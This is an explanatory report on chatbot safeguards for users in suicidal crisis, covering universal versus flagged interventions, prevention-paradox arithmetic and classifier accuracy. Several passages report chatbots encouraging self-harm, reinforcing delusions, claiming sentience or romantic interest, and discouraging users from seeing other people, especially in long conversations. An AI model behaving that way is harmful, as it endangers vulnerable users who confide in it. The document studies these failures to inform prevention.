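# Protecting chatbot users in a mental health crisis: light safeguards for everyone or intensive ones for flagged users

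## The decision and the ideas needed to make it

General-purpose chatbots are programs that can hold a conversation on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers did not build them as mental health services, but people bring their troubles to them, and some of those people are considering suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. With that many users, even a very rare kind of conversation happens many thousands of times a day.

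The company that runs a chatbot (the operator) has limited money, staff and user patience for protecting people in a crisis. It can use them for *universal safeguards*, which reach every user, or for *targeted safeguards*, which start only after a *flag*. A flag is a mark, set by software or a human reviewer, that a user or conversation may involve a crisis. The software is usually a *classifier*, a model that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as possible suicide risk or no risk. Other users or third parties can also report concerns to the operator, and Anthropic, for instance, has separate procedures for these reports.

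For a time, OpenAI had few safeguards of either kind, whether light ones for everyone or intensive ones for flagged users. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so nothing triggered a flag for these users. Safety researchers suggested a light safeguard for everyone, nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small, and the company did not pursue it until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of the article.

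### Reach and intensity

Safeguards differ in reach, meaning how many users they affect, and in intensity, meaning how much they do to each user. Intensity includes both the help a safeguard gives and what it takes away in time, privacy or freedom to talk. An operator can set reach and intensity separately, so if each is either low or high, there are four combinations. People often present the choice as between only two of these, light safeguards for everyone or intensive ones for a few.

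| | Reaches every user | Starts after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | A reminder to take a break in a long session | A banner with a helpline |
| **Heavy** | An age check, or a ban on a topic | Human review, with an alert to another person |

A break reminder takes a few seconds of a user's time. A timer triggers it, without any judgement about the user's state of mind, so it counts as universal even though short visits never trigger it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This figure doesn't show that the reminders caused users to stop, because there was no comparison group that saw no reminder, and plenty of chats end within five minutes anyway.

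Age checks and topic bans also apply to everyone, but they can affect users much more. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains that everyone who opens an account for Claude's consumer service must affirm that they are 18 or over, and that the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. This requirement barely affects adults but shuts a sixteen-year-old out of the service. A stricter check that required an identity document would also take away some of adults' privacy. A complete ban on discussing suicide would affect nurses, novelists and bereaved parents as well as people in danger.

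The helpline banner appears only when a conversation is flagged, and it places little burden on the person who sees it. Anthropic runs a small classifier over conversations on Claude.ai, and when it detects possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent), the user sees a banner with ways to reach human support. Anthropic also has the classifier flag fictional scenarios about suicide. A novelist who sees the banner by mistake can ignore it.

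Alerting another person is a more intensive safeguard. With Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, an adult user can name one other adult in advance to receive an alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that an alert may follow, and a small team of trained people reviews the situation before any alert goes out. Safeguards this intensive are new. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) surveyed company practice as of February 2026 for *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, and knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support. The companies only referred people to outside help.

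Separating reach from intensity helps show which safeguards an objection applies to. Suppose an operator decides that its classifier makes too many mistakes to justify alerting a user's mother. That is a good reason not to send the alert, but a weak reason not to show the user a banner in response to the same flag, because a mistaken banner does little harm. Similarly, the objection that an age check is heavy-handed does not by itself apply to break reminders. Operators can also use the four combinations of reach and intensity together, and most large operators now use several.

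### Default behaviour

*Default behaviour* is how the chatbot's model answers any user before any separate system has set a flag. It may be the most important protection, though it does not fit neatly into the grid. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent towards professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes this logic as "built into model behavior". Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions before each conversation and rewards it for appropriate replies during training.

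This trained safeguard looks universal in reach, since every user talks to the same model. But most users will never see its effect, because the trained response appears only when a person says something relevant. To the person who receives it, it feels like a targeted safeguard. Such responses are uncommon even in conversations about personal troubles. Anthropic found that Claude resisted what the user asked in fewer than 10% of counselling and coaching chats, typically for safety reasons such as refusing to support self-harm.

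Default behaviour, unlike a targeted safeguard, does not depend on flagging the user. No second system assesses the user, no suspicion has to be recorded, and no reviewer reads the conversation. The model must recognise the danger and respond to it in the same reply, so if it misses the danger, it will not respond to it. A separate classifier gives the operator a second chance to notice. OpenAI combines the two approaches when it reroutes sensitive conversations to a safer model. The user sees only a reply, as with default behaviour, but the rerouting is a targeted safeguard because software first picks out the conversation.

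Default behaviour is therefore best treated as universal when assessing cost and fairness, because the operator builds it once and everyone has it. But it helps only the people who speak up about their distress, so someone in danger who just asks for help with a spreadsheet gets nothing from it.

### Universal, selective and indicated prevention

Much of the evidence from trials uses public health terms for these choices. *Why we need to pursue both universal and targeted prevention* (Brodeur, Oliver and colleagues, 2024) uses the Gordon classification, which divides efforts to stop an illness before it begins into three kinds. *Universal prevention* covers a whole population. *Selective prevention* covers groups at raised risk, such as the children of parents with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. *Indicated prevention* covers individuals who already show early or mild symptoms.

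A break reminder is universal in this sense, and a banner or an alert that follows a flag comes closest to indicated prevention. Chatbots also have selective prevention, though the grid above has no column for it. For example, ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began to roll out in August 2026, switches on when a user's stated or estimated age is under 18 and limits conversations on sensitive topics. Teenagers get the same limits whether or not they show signs of a crisis.

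The two vocabularies don't match exactly, because whether someone counts as an early case depends on what the operator wants to prevent. If the aim is to prevent suicide, a person with suicidal thoughts who has never made an attempt is a candidate for indicated prevention. If the aim is to prevent depression, the same person may already have the illness, in which case a trial of depression prevention would have excluded them. Results on the onset of depression therefore don't apply straightforwardly to people in a suicidal crisis.

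The classification also doesn't establish which kind of measure does more good. One argument for universal measures is based on the *prevention paradox*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's finding that a measure can greatly benefit a population even though it offers little to each person.

### Two outcomes an operator may want to reduce

An operator has to decide what its safeguards are for before it can compare them. It may want to reduce suicide and self-harm among its users from any cause, or only the harm that its chatbot's replies cause or make worse. The second goal is part of the first, presumably a small part, since many things contribute to any suicide and most of them have nothing to do with software.

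The case for caring about harm from any cause is that an operator may be able to know when a user is at risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A company in that position could have some duty to help even if its chatbot did not cause the death. Some of these users also have no professional to turn to. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people who use AI for emotional support, about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 15% of the whole sample had received no professional mental health care in that time.

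Harm from the chatbot's replies is narrower, and the operator's responsibility for it is much harder to dispute. The same survey classifies three behaviours as harm-facilitating: encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the user from talking with other people or professionals, and reinforcing an ungrounded belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Because the 9.9% is only about seven messages, from a study of conversations that fed delusions, it shows that such replies happen but not how often ordinary users receive them.

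Preventing harm from a chatbot's replies can conflict with preventing harm from any cause. The surest way to prevent a harmful reply is to give no reply. Google's approach for Gemini, as described in Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 survey, came close to this. When software rated a prompt as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, the chatbot redirected the user to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. That design is almost perfect if only harm from replies counts, but its effect on harm from any cause depends on what the person does next, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a moment of crisis may itself be a harm. An operator that counts only bad replies also overlooks conversations that helped, such as one that led the user to call a friend.

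Lawsuits push operators towards the narrower aim. By February 2026 a court had coordinated mental health cases over ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It is far harder to sue over a conversation that ended politely with a helpline number than over a reply the plaintiff can quote. This is a reason to make operators state their aim openly, since they otherwise have an incentive to choose the design that leaves the least evidence.

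### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI seems to be the only large operator that has published the share of its users who show such signs, and it has done so only once. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sign. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a figure of 800 million weekly users. The last column repeats the calculation for one billion, assuming the shares have stayed the same, which nobody has publicly checked.

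| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

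One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The top row also uses two definitions. Its share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while its share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation generally.

OpenAI called these numbers an initial analysis that might change materially, and noted that because the events are so rare, a small difference in measurement changes the result a great deal. It also said that a system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful fraction of the true cases, as with a test for a rare disease. Some of the people counted in the table may therefore be in no danger. The table also misses people who are in danger but said nothing explicit, or nothing at all. The percentages measure what people type, and nobody has shown how closely that matches who is at risk.

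A weekly share also gives only a very wide range for the yearly number. The yearly total would be 1.5 million if the same people came back every week, and 78 million if they were different people each week. The actual total is somewhere between, and the difference matters a good deal to an operator planning anything more than a banner. Even one week's cases would be hard for people to review. At ten minutes a case (an invented but reasonable figure), 1.5 million cases would take 250,000 hours, or a full working week for about 6,250 reviewers. A "small team" can do the job only if far fewer cases reach it, either because few users have signed up or because the software passes on only the most alarming conversations.

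Newer figures are hard to find. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave a new count of 900 million weekly users but no new figure for the share in distress. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 child-safety reports for the first half of the year, but for suicide and self-harm it links to a protocol instead of giving a count. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

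Mengesha and colleagues therefore applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot in the United States. They estimated exposure, the number of conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, separately from harm, the number of those in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By these estimates, the share of those conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%, but their number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

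The totals are not very reliable. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and OpenAI warned that such rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the count of harmful conversations is probably too high. The exposure count may well be too low, because the 0.15% covers only explicit planning or intent, while the question was about suicidal thoughts in general. Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of only 59% to their own interpretation that use was growing while each conversation became safer. The calculation also assumes that users of other chatbots are like ChatGPT users, including users of companion apps such as Character.AI, which are especially popular with teenagers.

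## Working out where the harm falls among users

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Each of them is probably in far more danger than an ordinary user, but ordinary users outnumber them by more than 600 to one. Whether an operator should concentrate on the small group depends on how much of the total harm falls on it.

### Rose's argument

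Geoffrey Rose worked mainly on heart disease, at a time when prevention often meant finding and treating people with high blood pressure or cholesterol. He called this the *high-risk strategy*. In two papers, *Strategy of Prevention* (1981) and *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), he compared it with a *population strategy*, which lowers everyone's risk slightly. He argued that small changes across a whole population would often prevent more disease.

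One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as the mother gets older. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk per pregnancy, but they accounted for only 13% of the cases because they had only about 1% of the babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but accounted for about half of the cases.

The same thing can happen whenever most people have a low or middling risk and only a few have a high one. *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) gives the example of 300 million people who each have a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from some disease. Halving that chance would prevent 30 deaths, though nobody would notice the change in their own risk. Rose (1981) estimated that if men changed their diet to lower their cholesterol by a tenth throughout adult life, about one in 50 would avoid a heart attack by the age of 55. The other 49 would have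 eaten differently every day for 40 years, perhaps without any benefit.

Rose did not think the population strategy was better in every way. His 1985 paper lists strengths and weaknesses of both.

| | High-risk strategy | Population strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengths** | The help suits the individual; patients and doctors are motivated; money goes where the need is greatest; benefits are large compared with side effects | It can remove causes of the disease; it can prevent many cases; it changes social norms, which makes new habits easier to keep |
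| **Weaknesses** | Screening is difficult and costly; the help is temporary; most cases may lie outside the group; patients must behave differently from the people around them | Each person gains little; patients and doctors lack motivation; even small side effects may outweigh the benefit |

Screening was expensive for Rose because someone had to examine each patient, but a classifier can check an enormous number of chatbot messages at little expense. Most of the expense comes from having people respond to the flags. Side effects remain a serious problem for universal safeguards, and even an irritating message needs to do some good to justify showing it to a billion people. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose found the balance of benefit and risk "worrisome" when everyone is exposed to a measure and few can gain from it.

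Rose also described high-risk measures as "palliative". *Controlling the obesity pandemic* explains that they must continue indefinitely because they leave the causes of the risk in place. That describes a helpline banner, but it also describes most universal safeguards that an operator can offer. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) points out that a system that addresses people one at a time can act only on individuals. It can tell a drinker that alcohol is too easy to buy nearby, but it can't close the shop. A break reminder reaches everyone, as Rose's population strategy does, but it doesn't change anybody's debts, illness or loneliness. Rose favoured that strategy in large part because it could remove the causes of risk.

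Targeting also has a political advantage because, as Dockweiler and colleagues note, money and attention tend to go to measures with visible effects on identifiable people. An operator can count the alerts it sent but can't identify the users a universal safeguard saved. According to Feigin, Martins and colleagues (2023) in *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy*, Rose himself considered the two strategies complementary.

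### The share of harm among flagged users

Suppose that a share *f* of users has *R* times the risk of everyone else. If we count an ordinary user's risk as 1, the flagged users contribute *fR* to the total and the rest contribute 1 − *f*. The flagged users' share of all cases is therefore:

*fR* / (*fR* + 1 − *f*)

The table applies this to OpenAI's 0.15%. It also shows what a targeted safeguard would achieve if it cut each flagged user's risk by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

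| Risk of flagged users compared with others (*R*) | Their share of all cases | Share of all cases averted by a 20% cut in their risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 times | 13% | 2.6% |
| 666 times | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 60% | 12% |

The last column shows how much a universal safeguard would have to lower everyone's risk to do as much good as the targeted one. A 3% reduction would do slightly more good than the targeted safeguard if *R* were 100, but only a quarter as much if *R* were 1,000.

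Nobody has published a value of *R* for chatbot users, but death rates give some idea of how large it could be. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes a US suicide rate of 13 per 100,000 people a year. If that rate applied to ChatGPT's users, an *R* of 1,000 would mean that about 5% of the flagged group died by suicide each year. That is hard to believe, because the figure is about 0.5% for people in their first year out of a psychiatric hospital, who are one of the highest-risk groups in psychiatry. If flagged users were in as much danger as those patients, *R* would be about 40 and flagged users would account for less than 6% of suicides.

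Risk can be much more concentrated over shorter periods. In the first week after discharge, patients die by suicide at a rate equivalent to nearly 3% a year. If a flag identified equally dangerous weeks, *R* would be about 340 during those weeks, and the people flagged at any given time would account for about a third of suicides. These comparisons are rough because ChatGPT's users live in many countries and differ in age from the US population, but they suggest that a flag is more useful for prompting immediate action than for labeling an account long-term.

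An operator can also change *f*. If it flagged 5% of users, and their average risk was 20 times that of the rest, they would account for about half of all cases. The operator could not do as much for each of them, but the trade-off may be worthwhile. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* applies Rose's reasoning within high-risk groups, arguing that a short, simple measure for many people at high risk may prevent more suicides than a long, complex one for a few.

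The formula covers only risk, and people at high risk don't always benefit much from help. *The High-benefit Approach* makes this point about medicine, where some high-risk patients don't respond to treatment but still suffer its side effects. Similarly, a person who has already called a helpline several times may be in great danger but gain nothing from seeing the number again, so the 20% in the table could be much too high for a banner.

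### When the prevention paradox applies to suicide

Rose's conclusion holds only if risk rises gradually across the population, with no small group at such high risk that it accounts for most cases. The evidence on suicidal thoughts mostly fits this. Teismann and colleagues describe a study of more than 80,000 people who answered a standard depression questionnaire, which included a question about thoughts of death or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Over the next four years, about 1 in 3,000 of those who reported no such thoughts died by suicide, compared with about 10 in 3,000 of those who reported them almost every day. A tenfold difference is large for the people concerned, but far below the several hundredfold difference needed for a group of 0.15% to account for half of all suicides. Explicit planning or intent indicates more danger than a questionnaire answer, so *R* for flagged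 users is probably higher than ten.

The universal measure also has to work on people at low risk. Preventive treatment for heart disease meets this condition unusually well. Feigin and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 trials, with 358,707 participants, in which drugs that lower blood pressure reduced the relative risk of heart attacks and strokes by similar amounts whatever people's starting blood pressure. Treating people with ordinary blood pressure can therefore prevent some of the many cases among them. Feigin and colleagues also cite a modelling study of treating only people at high risk. It found that perfect detection and treatment of the 6% at highest risk would reduce major heart disease and strokes by at most 11%.

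Suicide prevention has no equivalent of the blood pressure drugs used against heart disease. Sparks, Marvin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Prediction*, cite the success with heart disease to argue that the United States should offer universal programmes that build resilience. They propose Stress Control, a course that teaches people to cope with stress, anxiety and depression, but acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether it prevents suicide. The analogy with heart disease is a reason to run that test, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be.

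Many universal safeguards in chatbots probably fail this condition. A helpline number shown to everyone, for example, can help a person in a crisis but does almost nothing for someone planning a holiday, so nearly all its benefit goes to the people a good classifier would have flagged. Showing it to everyone helps only because it reaches those the classifier misses. Safeguards that depend on users' effort have a further weakness. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* argues that population measures are unlikely to achieve what Rose hoped for if people have to engage with information to benefit. A break reminder has this weakness because it works only if the user decides to stop, but a change in the chatbot's default behaviour requires no effort from the user.

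### People rated low-risk and people who tell no one

A service that concentrates on the patients it considers most at risk can miss many of those who later die by suicide. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that divided patients into high-risk and lower-risk groups. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients and 0.9% of the others died by suicide. But the lower-risk groups still contained 44% of the people who died. Large and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured studies with stronger results, so the true share may be higher.

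*Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* quotes a higher estimate, that about 60% of suicides in the year after discharge from hospital would occur among patients rated lower-risk. The extreme case is a single study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders, described in *Pokorny's complaint*. Of those patients, 46 died by suicide, and none of them had been in the high-risk group, which was small.

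A Swedish study shows that a large group at lower risk can account for most suicides. It followed 48,649 people for 21 to 31 years after a hospital admission for a suicide attempt. Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* that 83.8% of these patients had made a less dangerous kind of first attempt. Of this group, 10.5% later died by suicide, accounting for 74.4% of all the suicides in the study. By the same figures, nearly 19% of the remaining patients died by suicide, so their risk was not quite double. In a few small subgroups, the risk was much higher.

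All these people were already patients, and everyone in the Swedish study had attempted suicide, so even those rated low were at high risk compared with the general public. The studies therefore show what is lost when a service helps only the highest-rated people in a group already in danger. They do not show that most suicides occur among people with no sign of trouble. Turner and colleagues conclude that every patient who arrives after an attempt or in a suicidal crisis should get a standard course of care, whatever their rating. In a chatbot, that would still be a targeted safeguard, but it would start at a low level of estimated risk. An operator that sends only the most alarming conversations to human reviewers should expect many of the deaths to occur among users who were flagged but saw only a banner.

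Some people never become patients or say anything that could lead to a rating. According to Teismann and colleagues, about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others about them. Sparks and colleagues put the figure for patients at up to 50%, and list fear of stigma, career damage and loss of confidentiality among the reasons. In other surveys Teismann and colleagues cite, 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

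These figures describe what people tell other people. Users may be more open with a chatbot, as the woman in NPR's report was, because it seems less likely to judge them or act on what they say. No operator has published an estimate of how many users with suicidal thoughts mention them. If users learn that mentioning suicidal thoughts can trigger an alert or lead to a person reading the conversation, some will probably stop mentioning them, and the flagged group will contain a smaller share of the people in danger.

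### A model in which targeting does better

Skinner, Occhipinti and colleagues (2023), in *Population-level effectiveness of alternative approaches to preventing mental disorders*, reached a conclusion that goes against Rose. Their mathematical model covers people aged 12 to 24, and its outcome is mental disorder in general. It places each person in one of four groups:

- no symptoms and an ordinary risk
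- no symptoms but a raised risk, for example because a parent has depression
- mild symptoms
- a full mental disorder

In the model, people without symptoms can develop mild ones, and people with mild symptoms can develop a disorder. Nobody can recover or skip the mild stage. People leave the model when they turn 25 or die.

Skinner and colleagues set the rates so that the model matches Australian figures, with 18.6% of young people having mild symptoms and 7.80% a disorder. Each year, about 3.25% of those with mild symptoms develop a disorder, which is roughly 0.6% of all young people. The disorder lasts about 13 years on average, so the share of young people with a disorder settles near 7.8%.

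Each kind of prevention then changes one part of this process. Skinner and colleagues based the size of the change on average effects from trials of preventing depression and anxiety. They assumed that 40% of young people had a raised risk, and that this group developed symptoms at twice the ordinary rate.

| Kind of prevention | What it reduces | Size of the reduction | Young people with a disorder afterwards |
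|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.80% |
| Universal | The rate at which everyone develops mild symptoms | 21% | 6.55% |
| Selective | The share of the raised-risk group that still has extra risk | 44% | 7.17% |
| Indicated | The rate at which mild symptoms become a disorder | 31% | 5.93% |

Selective prevention does worst even though it has the largest effect on the people who get it. That group's extra risk causes only 29% of new cases of mild symptoms (0.4 of every 1.4), so removing less than half of that risk can't prevent many cases. Choosing a different group rarely solves this. Skinner and colleagues looked at estimates for many risk factors and found that the strong ones, which at least triple the risk, affect about 10% of young people or fewer, while the common ones raise the risk only moderately. Special settings for teenagers have the same limitation if they are meant to find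 most of the users in danger, though there may be other good reasons to have them.

In the model, indicated prevention reduces disorders more than universal prevention does, partly because the trials found that it had a larger effect on each person. It can also reach every future case, because everyone in the model has mild symptoms before developing a disorder. Rose's objection that a high-risk strategy misses most cases therefore doesn't apply here. If the two kinds of prevention had the same effect per person, they would reduce disorders by almost the same amount.

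Skinner and colleagues' indicated group is also very large, at 18.6% of young people, which is more than a hundred times the share of ChatGPT users in OpenAI's estimate. The result assumes that help reaches all of them. Entering lower coverage into the model's equations shows that indicated prevention does worse than universal prevention if it reaches fewer than about 70% of the people with mild symptoms. If it reached only half, 6.9% of young people would still have a disorder.

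Chatbot flags almost certainly don't meet the condition that every future case is flagged first. Some users in danger never mention it, some mention it in words too vague for the classifier, and some confide in a different company's chatbot. A crisis can also develop after a person's last conversation. An operator could get closer by flagging milder signs, such as hopelessness, but it would then flag many more people and need a response light enough to give to all of them. Skinner and colleagues' result therefore supports broad, early help for people with some sign of distress much more than it supports intensive help for the 0.15%.

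### Harm from the chatbot's own replies

The calculation changes if the operator wants to prevent harm that its chatbot causes or worsens. A reply that encourages self-harm will nearly always come in a conversation where the user has raised the subject. Mengesha and colleagues make the same assumption in their count of harmful conversations. The condition in Skinner and colleagues' model is therefore nearly met for this kind of harm, and a system that examined every conversation about suicide could in principle catch almost all of it.

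A chatbot can reinforce a delusion or discourage a user from seeing friends without either side mentioning suicide. A classifier trained only on suicide risk would probably miss these conversations.

Harmful replies may also be concentrated in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, which analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, found that the chatbot professed romantic interest or described itself as sentient much more often in longer conversations. Such messages may also keep people talking, so it's unclear which leads to which.

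Length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened, because a longer conversation contains more replies that could go wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 replies to a user in distress is harmful. The chance of at least one harmful reply is then 0.5% in a conversation with five replies and 18% in one with 200. If 1% of these conversations were long and the rest were short, the long ones would account for 27% of the conversations with a harmful reply. If each reply in a long conversation were also ten times as likely to be harmful, that share would be 64%. These inputs are invented, but they show that if safeguards weaken in long conversations, most of the harm could fall in a small share of conversations.

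Harm may be less concentrated in long conversations now than it was in early 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its newer models stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations in its own tests on difficult cases. It has not published how harmful replies in ordinary use are divided between short and long conversations, though it is in a good position to find out, because an operator can measure the length of a conversation exactly, unlike a user's state of mind.

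The operator also controls the cause of this harm, though it does not control the causes of suicide in general. It can retrain the model to respond more reliably in long conversations. This would be the kind of population strategy Rose preferred, because it removes a source of risk for everyone. Most users would never notice, and nearly all of the benefit would go to the few who talk to the chatbot for hours while in distress.

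## Working out what a flag reveals

An operator cannot observe which users are thinking about suicide. It has only a classifier's flags, and some of them are wrong. The share that are wrong depends as much on how rare true cases are as on the classifier's accuracy, and true cases are very rare on a general chatbot.

### From accuracy to the share of flags that are right

Three numbers determine the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged users who are true cases. The *base rate* is the share of users who are true cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it leaves unflagged.

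Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test detects 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the people who test positive have the disease, even though the test is correct for 99% of those who take it.

If *b* is the base rate, the same steps give a general formula, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

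positive predictive value = (*b* × sensitivity) / (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity))

OpenAI calls positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". It says of its own flags, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." An operator trades precision against recall when it chooses a threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a safeguard starts.

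### The audit of Ash

Accuracy figures from real conversations are scarce. The most useful ones come from Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations from September and December 2025. A large language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. To check the model, clinicians read a random 600 of these conversations without knowing which ones it had flagged. The table counts a conversation as flagged if at least three of the four readings found something.

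| | Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury | Clinicians found neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| **Not flagged** | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| **Total** | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The model flagged all six true cases and left 589 of the 594 others unflagged, a specificity of 99.2%. Six of its 11 flags (55%) were correct. The base rate was 1%, which is high because people use Ash to talk about their mental health.

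Most people use ChatGPT for things other than mental health support. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 true cases in every million users. A classifier as accurate as the one in the audit would flag all of them, along with about 8,400 of the other 998,500 users, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. With a billion users, it would raise 8.4 million false alarms a week.

Specificity greatly affects the results because it applies to users who are not in crisis, and that is nearly everyone. The table shows how the results for the same million users change with accuracy.

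| Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases flagged | True cases missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.2% | 1,500 | 0 | 8,400 | 15% |
| 54% | 99.2% | 810 | 690 | 8,400 | 9% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 1,500 | 0 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 600 | 1,000 | 47% |

As the last row illustrates, an operator that raises its threshold to increase specificity and avoid false alarms will usually miss more of the people it is looking for.

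A *likelihood ratio*, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), measures how many times more often a test flags true cases than other people. For the Ash model it is about 119. Multiplying the odds before a flag by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ChatGPT user whose odds of being a true case were 1 to 666 would therefore have odds of 119 to 666 once flagged, which is the same 15% probability.

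### How far the Ash figures carry over

The audit included only six true cases, so its estimate of sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. The interval for specificity is 98.1% to 99.7%. On a general chatbot, 4% of flags would be correct if both figures were at the low ends of their intervals, and 33% if both were at the high ends. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The rate of false alarms could also be higher for some groups of users than for others, which an average would not show.

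The 99.2% may well be too pessimistic for a general chatbot. Ash's non-cases probably include a lot of talk about despair, which is easier to mistake for suicidal thoughts than a request to fix a spreadsheet formula. If 5% of a general chatbot's users (an invented figure) discussed emotional troubles in a given week, and false alarms arose only among them, at Ash's rate, there would be about 400 false alarms per million users instead of 8,400, and 79% of the flags would be right.

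Counting users instead of conversations pushes the estimate the other way. The audit measured accuracy per conversation, but OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, and the classifier has ten chances to wrongly flag someone who has ten conversations a week. If the mistakes were independent, about 8% of such users would get a false flag each week, and fewer than 2% of flagged users would be true cases. The real share of true cases would probably be higher, because false alarms tend to come repeatedly from the same people, such as a crime writer, who could set off the classifier every day.

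The definitions of a true case don't match either. Stamatis and colleagues counted any suicidal thoughts or self-injury, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. ChatGPT's base rate would be higher under the broader definition. If it were 0.5%, 37% of flags would be correct at the same accuracy. Anthropic's definition is broader still because it includes fiction, so even a correct flag may be no evidence that the user is in danger.

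The 15% therefore illustrates how the base rate works and is not an estimate for ChatGPT. An operator can also improve on it by checking each flag again. In Ash's live system, a fast model flags anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model removes the mistaken flags.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement at Microsoft. Its detectors look for risky behaviour by the chatbot, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for friends, rather than for users in a crisis. On examples that a person had labelled, 76% of a simple classifier's flags and 80% of a language model's were correct. When the language model checked only what the classifier had flagged, 86% of the remaining flags were correct. The combination caught 76% of the risky examples, compared with 78% for the language model alone. A second check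 can only remove flags, so it cannot recover a case that the first one missed.

### Detecting distress and predicting suicide

The clinicians in the Ash audit had to decide what a person was expressing in a conversation. People who read the same conversation can usually agree on this, and in the main part of the audit, two reviewers agreed 97% of the time. Predicting whether the person will attempt suicide is far harder.

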